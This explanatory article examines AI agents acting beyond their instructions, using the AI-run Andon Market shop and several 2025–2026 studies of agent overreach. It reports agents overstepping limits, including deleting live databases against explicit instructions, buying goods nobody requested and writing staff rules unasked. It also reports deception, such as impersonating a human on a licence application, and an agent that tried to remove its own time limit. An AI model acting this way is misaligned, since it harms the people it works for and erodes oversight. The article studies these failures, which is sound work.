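# AI agents acting on their own initiative at work: making rules, striking deals and the limits of delegated discretion

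## What it means for an agent to act on its own initiative

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, payments and scheduling software. A few companies now give such agents a whole job, such as running a shop, and describe it in only a few sentences. A description that short leaves the agent to make most decisions as they come up, and it does things that nobody asked for. Whether anyone asked for an action and whether the agent had the authority to take it are separate questions, though they are easily confused.

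Two small events at Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an AI agent named Luna, raise the questions separately. In April 2026 NBC News reported, in *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, that Luna noticed a worker using a phone during a slow hour and then wrote stricter phone rules into the staff handbook. NBC also reported that a customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in exchange for a discount and got a free sweatshirt. Ryan, in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?*, retells both events for the retail trade and also describes how an NBC reporter later tried the customer's approach with a candle, and Luna declined.

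### The shop, its owner and its manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, owns the shop. Its founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, test how well AI agents run real businesses. They began with a vending machine in the office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. For Andon Market they signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. They told Luna to turn a profit. The shop opened on April 10, 2026. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a separate voice agent, Wren, talks to people on the phone.

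The founders have described Luna's initial instructions only loosely. Backlund told ABC News that they explained the task in a fairly simple prompt (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026). The company's launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, said Luna was free to "do whatever it wanted with" the leased space. The ABC report does not print the prompt, so outsiders have to infer what Luna may do from what the founders told reporters and which of its actions they let stand.

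Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name 13 days after the shop opened, lists Luna's tools as a bank account, procurement and inventory software, sales data, email, the chat program Slack, the phone system, the website, social media, and control of hiring and scheduling. Ryan also lists the security cameras, which Luna uses to monitor the staff. Luna has no body, so staff and contractors do any lifting or painting.

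It is less clear how much of this Luna may do unsupervised. Petersson told USA Today that Luna "has full autonomy" apart from the lease, which needed a human signature. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* carries that quotation and adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases, but includes no figure for "significant". Luna's post gives some idea of what falls below that threshold. Luna wrote that it had that week ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed consignment deals for art and changed employees' schedules, all before any human had approved.

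Luna interviewed and chose the shop's workers (two or three, depending on the report), but Andon Labs employs them. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and quotes the company's assurance that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". Humans also deal with the consequences of some of Luna's decisions. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

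### Principal, mandate, discretion and escalation

The terms for arrangements like this come from the law and economics of delegation, and most of them apply to AI agents with little change.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Luna's principal is Andon Labs. Customers, suppliers and workers also send Luna requests, but they are not its principals.

The *mandate* is what the principal has authorised the agent to do, expressly or by clear implication. Luna's express mandate is to open a shop, spend from a given account and make a profit. The rest is implied. No published account records the founders telling Luna it could buy candles, but a gift shop needs stock, so authority to run the shop includes authority to buy them. This kind of inference gets weaker as an action gets further from what any shop obviously needs.

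*Discretion* is the range of choices the agent may make within its mandate without asking. Buying stock is part of Luna's job, so a large order is within its mandate, but the order is outside its discretion because a human has to approve it first.

*Escalation* means referring a decision to a human before acting, so it depends on the agent recognizing that the decision should be referred. An *approval gate* is a point where the system stops an action until a human permits it, whether or not the agent recognizes that the action needs approval.

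An agent can escalate too little or too much. *Under-escalation* is acting when the agent should have asked. Moneywise describes a case in which Luna arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the shop early on a Sunday morning, when the employee was not due to work. A message beforehand would have prevented the mistake. *Over-escalation* is asking when the agent should have acted. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it had been too cautious about pricing and inventory until Leah Stamm of Andon Labs told it to do the analysis, make the call and stop deferring everything. If the story is true, Stamm's instruction also widened Luna's discretion in a way that someone who had read only the original prompt would not know about.

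An *unprompted action* is one that no instruction or request called for. *Overreach* is an action outside the mandate. An action can be either one without the other, or both.

### Sorting four actions

The last two definitions give a two-by-two classification. The four actions below all come from agents that Andon Labs runs. Luna and Wren work at the San Francisco shop, and Mona manages the company's café in Stockholm.

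| | Inside the mandate | Outside the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompted** | Luna gives a sweatshirt to a customer who offers a video | Wren promises to ring a reporter back, though the system cannot make outbound calls |
| **Unprompted** | Luna tightens the phone rules in the staff handbook (arguably) | Mona poses as a human employee when applying for an alcohol licence (probably) |

Luna changed the handbook without being asked. It added the new rule in response to the camera footage, and neither Ryan nor Moneywise mentions anyone requesting one.

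It is harder to say whether the change was within Luna's mandate. Luna hires the staff, sets their hours and wrote the original handbook. The power to write a rulebook ordinarily includes the power to amend it, and nobody would be surprised if a human shop manager tightened a phone rule. However, Luna told Sherwood News that it refers "policy shifts" to the people at Andon Labs for sign-off, along with changes to store hours and big capital expenditures. A new phone rule might well be a policy shift, which would put the change outside Luna's discretion, though still within the general business of managing staff. But Luna's account is weak evidence of what the founders had actually reserved for themselves. In April, Luna told NBC why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit that the shop sold no tea.

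The founders' reaction does not settle the question of authority either, because an owner can dislike a decision that he authorised a manager to make. Petersson told NBC that when they saw the new rule they thought, "wow, it feels dystopian". Moneywise reports their discomfort but no reversal, and it is harder to say later that a manager lacked authority if the owner saw the decisions and let them stand. On balance, the change looks like a use of ordinary managerial power that nobody had thought to discuss in advance.

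It is unclear whether the sweatshirt deal counts as prompted, because the request came from a customer who stood to gain from it. Unlike a request from the principal, a customer's request cannot extend the agent's mandate and can only invite the agent to use authority it already has. Luna sets the prices and runs the publicity, so trading one item of stock for a possible video seems to fall within its job, whether or not the trade was a good one. The reporter failed to get a candle on similar terms, which suggests that Luna was exercising some choice rather than granting whatever a visitor proposed.

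Wren's promise has the same structure but a different result. Wren told the Sherwood News reporter who rang the shop that he would get a call back, and he never got one. Luna explained that the system can only receive calls and blamed its own briefing of Wren. The call prompted the promise, but Andon Labs can hardly have authorised its phone agent to make a promise the shop had no means of keeping. This could be called a plain error instead of overreach, but the two are hard to separate when an agent makes commitments to outsiders, because the outsider hears a promise either way.

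Mona's case is the most serious of the four. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee in the licence application because it expected officials to give a human priority over an AI. Applying for the licence may well have been part of running a café, but the impersonation was Mona's own addition, and authority to deal with officials does not clearly imply authority to deceive them. Observer does not report an express prohibition, which is why the table has "probably".

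The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, written in August 2026 after Luna first dismissed a worker, argues that every decision of consequence at the shop has so far followed a human prompt, which would leave little in the unprompted row. That is a fair description of the dismissal. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own attendance policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, also had the impression that people had led the agent to the decision. But the claim holds for the phone rule only if a rule that binds people at work is of no consequence. One could also save the claim by counting the instruction to make a profit as a prompt for everything that follows, but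 then no agent ever acts unprompted, and the word no longer distinguishes the phone rule from the dismissal.

An agent can act within its mandate and still use poor judgment. Buying supplies was part of Luna's job, but The Star reports that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

The table also leaves out things an agent fails to do, which did at least as much visible damage to the business as anything Luna added. In April, Luna muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. In June, two visitors from Beth Israel Deaconess, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee on duty could not take any payment because no one had authorised the staff to do so. No one overreached, but the sale failed because only Luna had the authority to sell a mug. The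 way to judge such failures is to ask what the mandate required the agent to do, and whether the agent either did it or told somebody that it could not.

### Levels of autonomy

Yes-or-no questions about prompting and authority don't measure how much of a decision the human keeps, but engineers have scales that do. The classic one, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in a 1978 study of undersea robots, has ten levels. At the first, the human does everything. At the fifth, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a set time. From the seventh level up, the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at the seventh, reports only if the human asks at the eighth, reports only if its program determines that a report is worthwhile at the ninth, and ignores the human altogether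 at the tenth.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, has a scale for self-driving vehicles that runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and it must recognise when those conditions are about to end and ask the driver to take over. At level 4, it must also be able to bring the car to safety if nobody responds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed a scale for language-model agents with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver level is closest to SAE's level 3, because the agent works alone and turns to the user when it gets stuck or reaches a step that needs consent.

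Luna's level of autonomy at Andon Market varies by decision on all of these scales. Luna makes decisions about tinned seafood itself and humans may hear of them later, which is somewhere above Sheridan and Verplank's sixth level. For significant purchases and the dismissal in August, Luna proposed and humans approved, which is the fifth level. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that such businesses run without a single human decision-maker. That is true of some decisions at the shop, but not of several of the most important ones.

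Handing over is also much easier in some situations than in others. According to its post, Luna flagged a broken checkout tool to Andon Labs immediately. A broken tool is hard to miss, but there is no similar sign when an edit to a handbook becomes a change of policy. A driving system at least has conditions that its designers wrote down, while Luna had a simple prompt and whatever its owners had said to it since.

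### How far the evidence goes

Nearly everything above comes from businesses that one company set up and wants to publicize. Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing, but concedes that it may foreshadow how ordinary businesses will work. The founders are fairly open about their aim. Backlund told Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are, "and that's what we want to show". Petersson told NBC that they wanted to be transparent about all the models' shortcomings. The company may also have a commercial interest. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) noted in September that Andon Labs had announced it was opening up its platform.

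The stories may still be true, but all of this affects which ones reach the public. Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, and the ones that get repeated are those that readers find funny or disturbing. A few striking cases can therefore show that an agent is capable of rewriting a staff rule unasked, but not how often it does so or how often it leaves the rules alone in similar situations.

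The amount of coverage also overstates how much independent evidence there is. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists three articles from April 11, two of them under the same headline. Its labels for the harms are AI-generated. Ryan and Moneywise both rely on NBC for the phone rule, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

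Some of the cases have better support than others. Wren broke a promise it had made to the Sherwood News reporter, and NBC's reporter tested in person whether Luna would bargain. The evidence for the handbook change is what Petersson, a co-founder, told NBC. Moneywise doesn't print the old rule or the new one. When a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs that would separate human decisions from Luna's, Luna replied with a description of its working week.

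## Why agents do things they were not asked to do

An agent can do something nobody asked for even when its software has no fault. It starts with a broad goal, observes something relevant to that goal and infers a sub-goal that would help achieve it. If the agent has a tool that serves the sub-goal and no rule forbids the action, it acts.

### From a goal to an action

Suppose the owner of a gift shop tells an agent to run the shop and make a profit. On Wednesday a courier emails to say that sixty candles due the next day will arrive on Monday instead. The owner's instructions don't mention deliveries. But there is a street fair on Saturday and candles are what visitors buy, so the agent infers that it should get candles before then. It has a debit card and an account with a second wholesaler, and it spends $600 on an express order.

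Nobody asked the agent to place the order, but it is probably not overreach, because buying stock is part of running a shop. The same sub-goal could also have led the agent to tell the courier that the parcel contained medicine, or to send a worker to fetch the candles on her day off. The agent would arrive at either action by the same steps and would need only an email account. These steps explain why an agent acts unasked, but not whether its mandate covers the action. Luna's phone rule also fits this pattern, with the camera footage as the observation and the handbook as the tool.

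The owner could have prevented the purchase at each step. An agent that only answered questions about products would have had no reason to keep the shelf stocked. If the courier had written to the owner instead, the agent would not have learned of the delay. Without a debit card, it could only have recommended the order, and a rule that the owner must approve new suppliers would have required it to ask before ordering.

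The agent can also do less than the owner wants. It might never open the courier's email, or might fail to connect it with the fair. It might treat the second wholesaler as off limits and tell nobody about the problem. The owner then has an empty shelf on Saturday, even though the agent never overreached. Precautions against unwanted purchases make such failures more likely, because narrow goals and missing tools also block useful actions.

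How readily an agent acts depends on how it weighs the two mistakes. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, model this as a decision about whether to use a tool. Let θ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task needs the tool. Leaving out a needed tool costs c⁻, and using an unneeded one costs c⁺. The expected cost of using the tool is then (1 − θ)c⁺ and the expected cost of leaving it out is θc⁻, so the agent should use the tool whenever

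θ > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻) = 1 / (1 + r), where r = c⁻ / c⁺.

If the agent treats a missed step as nine times as bad as a needless one, r is 9 and the threshold is 0.1. It will take any step that seems to have more than a one-in-ten chance of being necessary. An agent with the opposite weights has a threshold of 0.9 and will rarely act without being asked. The shop agent bought the candles based on a guess about Saturday's trade, as an agent with a low threshold would.

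The model also predicts that vague instructions lead to more unneeded actions. A vague request makes many tools look slightly relevant, rather than just one or two clearly so, and when the threshold is low, slight relevance is enough for the agent to use them. The paper presents the model as a way of organising its results and doesn't claim that language models carry out the calculation.

### Vague requests and unstated limits

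Vagueness is the easiest of the candidate causes to test, because an experimenter can change the wording of a request and keep everything else the same. Zhang, Wan and colleagues did this in eight settings where agents handle private data, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. They wrote 720 requests at three levels of precision (precise, moderate and vague). All three versions of a request needed the same tools, so any extra tool calls came from the wording.

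Agents kept almost perfectly to the tools they needed when requests were precise, but went to about 2.7 times the necessary scope when requests were vague. All seven models in the study used more tools than necessary on average, from 1.18 times the minimum for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 times for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also failed to use the most tools that it did need, so its low figure may reflect general inactivity more than restraint. Changing how randomly the models chose their words had little effect, which suggests that the overuse is a stable tendency.

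The study counted a tool as necessary only if the user's literal words required it, though some users would welcome a little more than they asked for. It measured access to private data, so it supports claims about spending or staff rules only by analogy. Still, an instruction to make a profit is far less specific than a request about a bank account, so it leaves more for the agent to decide.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried several remedies. Of five changes to the prompt, only an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced the excess without leaving tasks undone, and whoever writes that list has to know what the task requires. Their SelfAudit procedure has the agent justify each planned call by reference to the request, and a filter then removes calls without a justification. This cut the privacy-related excess by 43%, mostly through the filter. The models could apparently recognise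 many of the unneeded calls when made to check.

The last step towards an unrequested action is the absence of a rule against it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programming agents. In one task, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted everything.

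The researchers ran tasks like this in two versions that differed only in whether they included a statement of what the user had consented to. Claude Code's overreach rate on the paired tasks was zero with the statement and 17.1% without it. Removing the statement raised the rate for every model they compared in this way, by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points.

This means that agents mostly respect a limit once somebody writes it down. But the authors think an agent that has read the limits in its prompt may just be matching its actions against the text, in which case its good behaviour is no evidence that it can work out a limit for itself. Nobody running a shop can list every limit in advance, so the ability to infer the unwritten ones matters more there than in a short programming task.

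In the same experiments, overreach depended on the framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, as well as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs under one framework and 27.7% under another. Rates were lowest under OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar problem in 19.51% of ordinary programming tasks, across four agents and five models. In one example, the user only asks the agent to move an old database to a new layout, and all four agents shown leak live passwords while doing it. But the researchers generated the tasks to elicit this behaviour, so the percentage doesn't measure how often a company's own programming agents will do the same.

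### Prompts, training, imitation and lost context

Some prompts encourage the agent to take charge. Anthropic tested the effect of such prompts on Claude Opus 4 and reported the results in the model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) in May 2025. In some tests, the model had access to a command line, found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and had instructions along the lines of "take initiative". It frequently took drastic action, such as locking the users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic said that earlier models had also done this, though less readily, and advised caution with prompts that encourage such initiative.

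Those tests combined a goal, an alarming observation, a powerful tool and encouragement to use it. They show that the combination is dangerous, but not how much the encouragement adds. Milder encouragement is common in business. If Luna's account is right, Leah Stamm's instruction to make the call and stop deferring was an example, and a sensible response to an agent that asked too often.

Training may also matter. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model that has learned to treat an unfinished task as the worst outcome would have the low threshold described above. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that excessive tool use is the same over-helpfulness that makes chatbots flatter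 their users, expressed in actions. Their results are consistent with this, but their study compared finished models. A direct test would train the same model several times with different penalties for unneeded actions.

Agents may also act unasked because they imitate people. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about how people run businesses, and a human manager with a late delivery would start calling other suppliers without waiting to be told. Imitation is hard to distinguish from sound reasoning in such cases, because both lead to the same order of candles. The difference is easier to see when a human habit makes no sense for the agent. Wren's promise to call a reporter back, on a system that cannot make calls, looks more like a receptionist's habit than a plan, though one anecdote is weak evidence.

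Finally, an agent can lose track of what it was told. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the software around it often condenses older messages to make room. The summary might leave out an instruction to ask before using a new supplier but keep the goal of making a profit. The agent could also fail to act if the summary leaves out a promise to a customer or a note about Saturday's fair.

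### Testing whether agents keep to their authority

These experiments each vary one thing in a fairly artificial task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which a real agent had exceeded its instructions. They found the cases in forum posts, news reports, policy documents and research papers.

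Each task has a "contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there. If it publishes some of the user's private code in a forum reply and then reports the right fix, it has completed the task but exceeded its authority.

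The benchmark therefore tests for overreach, whether or not the action did any harm. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a list of emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. This counts as overreach even though the emails were only promotions.

The researchers classified the pressures that lead agents to overstep into 14 triggers. Five come from the principal's instructions or settings, and nine come from the agent's surroundings. The shop examples in this table are invented.

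| Source | Trigger | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Vague scope: the principal names an outcome but no stopping point | "Sort out the candle problem" |
| Instructions | Ambiguity: a phrase has two workable meanings | "Clear the old candles" could mean sell them or throw them away |
| Instructions | Lingering instruction: an expired order still seems to apply | Permission to pay for express post, given last December |
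| Instructions | Unranked priorities: no option satisfies every demand | Never run out of candles, and never exceed the stock budget |
| Instructions | Conflicting authorisations: a setting and a message disagree | The settings allow any supplier, but today's message names one |
| Surroundings | Information from another session | Card details left over from an earlier purchase |
| Surroundings | Too much material, which blurs an early detail | A spending cap two hundred emails back |
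| Surroundings | A tempting item next to the task | An unpaid invoice beside the courier's email |
| Surroundings | An inconvenient proper route | A long order form, when a one-click checkout is open |
| Surroundings | Changed technology: a system no longer works as documented | A "save draft" button that now places the order |
| Surroundings | Changed social circumstances | A complaint due to go to a supplier whose warehouse has just burned down |
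| Surroundings | Persuasion by someone without authority | A courier who says that every shop pays the release fee |
| Surroundings | Malicious text that commands an action | Hidden text on a tracking page that orders a payment |
| Surroundings | Malicious forgery that changes the apparent authority | A fake email from the owner approving a new supplier |

The researchers expanded the 44 original tasks to 286 by changing the setting, stakes or trigger. They ran each task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but didn't otherwise intervene.

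Agents overreached in 19.2% of AuthorizationBench runs. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's framework had the lowest rate, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 at the same effort in the same framework had the highest, 26.6%. Average rates differed little between frameworks, ranging from 18.1% to 19.7%, and OpenHands did not have the large advantage that Qu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that AuthorizationBench deliberately uses no access controls to block the unauthorised actions.

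Thinking for longer didn't help overall either, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol improved with more effort, from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The most informative comparison uses 87 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the pressure is malicious. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted a malicious text and in 23.5% when the pressure was ordinary. Developers have worked hard on defences against planted instructions, which may have made models less likely to follow them, but an ordinary pressure such as an unpaid invoice in an email doesn't look like an attack. In another 91 pairs, which differed in whether the unauthorised action would do direct harm, the rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

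Zhang, Li and colleagues go too far when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built into every task a pressure that had caused trouble before, and most errands contain no such pressure. However, the test can also miss unauthorised actions, because it checks only for those listed for each task. Runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it managed a shop for months. The researchers also don't report a separate rate for each trigger, so the benchmark can't show whether vague instructions do more damage than, say, lost context.

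The researchers didn't test a remedy, but agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, effort and type of task. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, since agents may ask more often when they were already going to be careful. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal that agents put to it, whereas a busy shop owner might approve one without reading it properly.

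In 68.4% of the runs where an agent both overreached and contacted the user, the agent did not contact the user until after its first unauthorised action. Contact that late may still let the user limit the damage, but it isn't escalation, because the agent has already made the decision.

Some agents in the benchmark did not finish their tasks, but an agent that fails to finish can still act outside its task. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort completed only 60.8% of its tasks in OpenHands, often because it kept exploring until it ran out of turns. In one run, the user wanted a sales target from the agent's workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file, but never completed the task.

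Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* and found that the more capable ones were worse at respecting limits. Each task offers a permitted but laborious route and a forbidden shortcut, and the permitted steps turn up details that make the shortcut look like the natural next step. For instance, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks crossed a limit in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind Luna, completed 92.3% of the tasks and crossed a limit in 57.1% of runs.

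AuthorizationBench, by contrast, found no correlation between completing tasks and overreaching. The range of models tested probably explains much of the disagreement. Cao and colleagues included some weak models, and the one with the lowest violation rate, 2.9%, completed only about a quarter of its tasks; a model that gives up early doesn't get far enough to take the shortcut. Their six best performers had nearly identical completion rates but quite different violation rates, which is compatible with the AuthorizationBench result. It seems that an agent needs a certain competence to overreach at all, and that beyond this point more competence doesn't reliably increase or reduce overreach.

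The researchers describe their benchmark as a stress test, and most of the violations consisted of collecting more data than the task allowed. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore does not mean that Luna exceeds its authority more than half the time. The researchers also checked 20 tasks by hand and confirmed a workable permitted route in only 70% of them. However, at least one run succeeded without a violation on 86% of the tasks they analysed, so the models usually had a permitted way to complete the task.

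### Failures that people reported

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when agents are in ordinary use, rather than under the researcher-chosen conditions of a benchmark. It draws on 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers used a language model to pick out descriptions of an agent handling a delegated task badly, and sorted the resulting 6,623 instances into 23 categories.

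Agents acted outside the scope of the task in 498 of the instances (7.5%). They escalated too little in another 276 (4.2%) and too much in 81 (1.2%). Failures to get the work done were more common than any of these. Agents kept running without making progress in 1,017 instances, the largest category, and stopped before the task was complete in 301.

None of these figures measures how often a failure occurs. That would require counting the occasions on which it could have happened, and Reddit has no record of the tasks that went well. The 7.5% is a share of complaints, so it would rise if users complained less about other problems, even if agents behaved as before.

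Comparing the number of complaints in two categories is also unreliable. Each number depends on both how often the failure happens and how likely someone is to notice it and write about it. There are 3.4 times as many reports of under-escalation as of over-escalation, but the two failures could be equally common if users are 3.4 times as likely to post about an agent that wiped a folder without asking as about one that asked a pointless question. This is plausible because people in a follow-up survey rated over-escalation among the least serious failures. The bias might also run the other way, because the same people thought under-escalation would be hard to notice, and users can't report actions they never discover.

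The survey by Mittal and colleagues is good evidence that the number of Reddit posts about a failure doesn't measure how often it happens. They showed 73 experienced users descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The ranking of the categories by these answers had essentially no correlation with their ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had encountered it, but no participant had mentioned it when describing a failure from memory. Only 14 to 17 people judged each category, so the survey can't supply reliable rates either.

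In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied more serious cases, using 695 incidents from two public databases of harm and controversy involving AI. They identified 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could involve several. The most common, with 261 cases, was "boundary violation", in which the system did more than the user had asked or reached further than the user understood. The user was involved at each step in 170 of these cases, and the agent worked largely by itself in the other 91.

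The collection contains more boundary violations with closely involved users because it contains more incidents with such users overall. Boundary violations make up about 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy, so these figures don't show that close supervision causes them. Both shares also depend on which incidents journalists chose to cover. The category includes more than overreach by business agents. For example, it includes an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional portrait.

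The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show how agents got from a goal to an action in real events. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. The agent inferred a sub-goal the user didn't have, which was to buy the eggs. People often look for a product before buying it, but a request for information doesn't authorise a purchase. The agent was able to act on its mistake because the card was stored.

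In one case, a volunteer who maintains a piece of software rejected a contribution because an AI agent had written it. The agent looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Its task was to contribute code, and it seems to have inferred that it should put pressure on the person blocking that task. The post was unprompted, and no contributor's mandate plausibly extends to attacking a maintainer's reputation.

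Sometimes an agent goes beyond its task because its tools allow it to. An agent doing routine work for the company PocketOS found an access token, a kind of digital key, that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token could also be used to delete live data, and the agent used it to delete the company's main database and the backups in about nine seconds. The agent had no authority to do this, but the system allowed it because the token gave it access.

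The best-known incident shows that an explicit rule doesn't always stop an agent. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a company founder's live database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. This is the clearest overreach of the four cases, because the founder had expressly forbidden the action. It also complicates the finding that agents respect limits once somebody states them, though in the experiments by Qu and colleagues the statement of consent was part of a single short task. The founder's prohibition was also only text, which can't physically prevent an action, and Wang and colleagues argue that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions.

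Incident databases contain much less information about agents that fail to act. None of the 12 kinds of failure covers an agent that left its job undone, and the researchers excluded cases without an actual failure or harm. A missed order of candles would also usually go unreported outside the shop, unlike a deleted database, which makes the news.

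## Making and enforcing rules for staff

Luna changed the phone rule by editing one document, but for a rule to affect staff, a manager has to observe what they do, write the rule, announce it, remember it, enforce it and decide when to make exceptions. Luna has written rules without being asked, but it has done much worse at the later steps. It lost track of its own attendance policy, and one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Luna recommended dismissal.

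### Choosing the staff

Luna's first staff decisions were about hiring. Andon Labs had told it to find someone to run the shop from day to day, but Luna settled the details. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that Luna wrote the advertisement for a "Store Operations Associate", set the pay and decided how people should apply. At first the only benefit it offered was a discount on merchandise, with no health insurance.

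Luna told NBC it received over 100 applications, and Andon Labs says Luna interviewed about 20 people. The interviews took place over Google Meet and lasted five to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Some applicants got an offer after a single call. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, as a human shop manager might have. It is unclear whether longer interviews would have screened out the worker who was later often late, since punctuality is hard to judge in any interview.

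Luna also decided not to tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, it replied that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones before they had read about the role. That explains why Luna left the fact out of the advertisement, but not why it kept quiet in the interviews, when applicants had already read about the role. The defence is also odd because good applicants would want to know a fact that would deter them.

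As a result, people found out at different times that Luna was an AI. When one applicant remarked during the call that Luna's camera was off, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Felix Johnson, one of the two people Luna hired before the opening, told NBC News that after his interview he was impressed, "a little jarred and very surprised". An applicant who never asked and didn't get the job may never have found out. The painter of the shop's mural, a contractor Luna had found through Yelp, found out only after confronting Luna, and said the experience "felt a bit like a scam".

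Neither NBC nor News Anyway reports that anyone told Luna to keep quiet about being an AI, so it seems to have made that choice unprompted. Its authority to run the hiring plausibly covers what goes into an advertisement, but less clearly covers letting applicants assume they are talking to a person. Andon Labs knew about the practice, since one of its staff asked about it, and NBC doesn't report that the company told Luna to stop.

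Success' *working for an ai manager* makes the more serious claim that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of the man it hired. Neither NBC nor The Next Web mentions this in its account of the hiring. A difference in role could also produce such a gap, since NBC describes Johnson as the store lead. The claim is too weak to rely on without pay records.

When Andon Labs' café in Stockholm needed a barista, its lead agent similarly advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026).

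### The phone rule

Luna monitors the staff through still images from a security camera. Petersson told NBC that Luna wrote the stricter phone rule after seeing one worker on a phone during a particularly quiet hour.

A still image is poor evidence for a rule like this, because it can show that somebody is holding a phone but not why. Luna communicates with people over Slack and by telephone, so the worker could have been reading a message from Luna. If the worker was just passing the time, the shop lost little, because there was hardly anyone to serve. A human manager who minded would probably have spoken to the worker first. Luna can't walk over to the counter, and its tools make changing the handbook about as easy as messaging one person. But a handbook change applies to all staff and stays in force after the quiet hour is over.

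The episode covers only the first two stages, observing and writing. NBC gives neither the old wording nor the new, so "stricter" might mean anything from keeping phones out of customers' sight to a complete ban. It also doesn't report whether Luna announced the change or just saved the new text, when the rule took effect, or whether anyone was disciplined for breaking it.

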